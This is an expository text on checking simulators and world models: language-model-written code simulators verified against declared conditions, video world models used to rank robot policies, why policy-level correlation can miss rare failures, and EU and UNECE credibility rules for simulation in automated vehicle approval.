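A person can write down the complete rules of some environments, such as a board game, an inventory system or a software protocol. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write simulators of such environments as programs. They accept a program if it runs without errors and keeps declared conditions true, for example that a stock level never becomes negative. A second language model can also review the program.

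On three small test worlds with known rules, the accepted programs predicted all 24 runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one error in every run. A neural network trained on 10,000 transitions got every prediction wrong when the inputs lay far outside its training range, while the programs got them all right.

If the program contains the true rules, its distance from the environment is 0, and errors cannot build up over time. But passing the checks does not establish that the rules are true. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weak language model, every program it wrote passed the checks, and none was fully correct. A program in which the machine never fails would also pass, since it violates no declared condition. An engineer can, however, read the code and notice that the transition to failure is missing, which is nearly impossible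 with the weights of a neural network. The approach is limited to environments with a symbolic description, and Schwoebel and colleagues leave camera images to learned models.

### How developers check learned simulators

Developers of video world models mostly check whether simulated and real tests rank policies in the same order. The 1,600 real trials in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* covered ordinary scenes and scenes with a new background, an added toy or an unfamiliar object. For the best policy, simulated and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the largest drop in success. People judged whether each simulated run had succeeded. In some of the simulated videos, objects appeared from nowhere.

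Other projects use similar checks. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes WorldGym, which preserved the relative ranking of robot policies. It reproduced the robot arm's movements well, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult. *WorldEval* (2025) trained a video model on 1,400 real robot trajectories and measured how closely the simulator's results correlated with real success rates and how badly it misranked policies.

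The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such agreement depends on which policies the developers compared. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits the simulator's errors. For driving, the survey lists GAIA-3, a world model from Wayve that developers can use to evaluate policies. It also describes OmniDreams, which generates only the sensor images and leaves traffic and physics to a conventional simulator. That division could make certification easier, because engineers can inspect the physics equations and need data mainly for the images.

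A simulator can miss rare failures even when policies' simulated and real success rates are highly correlated. Suppose eight policies have real failure rates between 10% and 80%, and the simulator reproduces them perfectly except that it omits a fault that injures someone in one run in 1,000. The correlation would still be almost exactly 1. There are also too few trials to reveal such a fault, since even 80 trials of a policy without a failure only show that its failure probability is below 3.7%.

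The correlation across policies also differs from the one in Sim2Val, which is between paired simulated and real runs of one policy. A simulator could give every policy the right success rate but fail in different scenarios from the real system. The correlation across policies would then be 1, but the correlation between paired runs of any one policy could be 0, and the simulated runs would not reduce the number of real tests that policy needs. Developers who want to run fewer real tests should therefore report how often individual simulated and real runs agree, especially when the real run fails.

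### What regulators ask for

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the intended conditions of use. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) developed a similar framework, and the new UN rules on automated driving that UN News reported in June 2026 also include credibility criteria for virtual testing.

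Under the EU regulation, manufacturers choose measures of performance, such as the distance to another vehicle, compare the simulated values with physical tests, and justify the accuracy they require. They must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, work out how it affects the results, and allow a suitable safety margin. The regulation does not prescribe a particular metric for the difference between simulation and reality.

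A bound from a bisimulation metric could support that margin. The manufacturer would add η to the simulated failure rate in a defined scenario and state the assumptions and confidence level. Such a bound is more informative than a correlation because it limits the error in the quantity the regulator cares about. It would address only one part of the assessment, which also covers how the manufacturer manages its tools and data.

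The bound is most realistic for scenarios that engineers can repeat hundreds or thousands of times on a test track. For deaths per mile, η would have to be below about one in 100 million. Establishing that takes at least the 275 million miles of real driving that simulation was supposed to replace, unless the manufacturer can justify strong assumptions about how fatal crashes happen.
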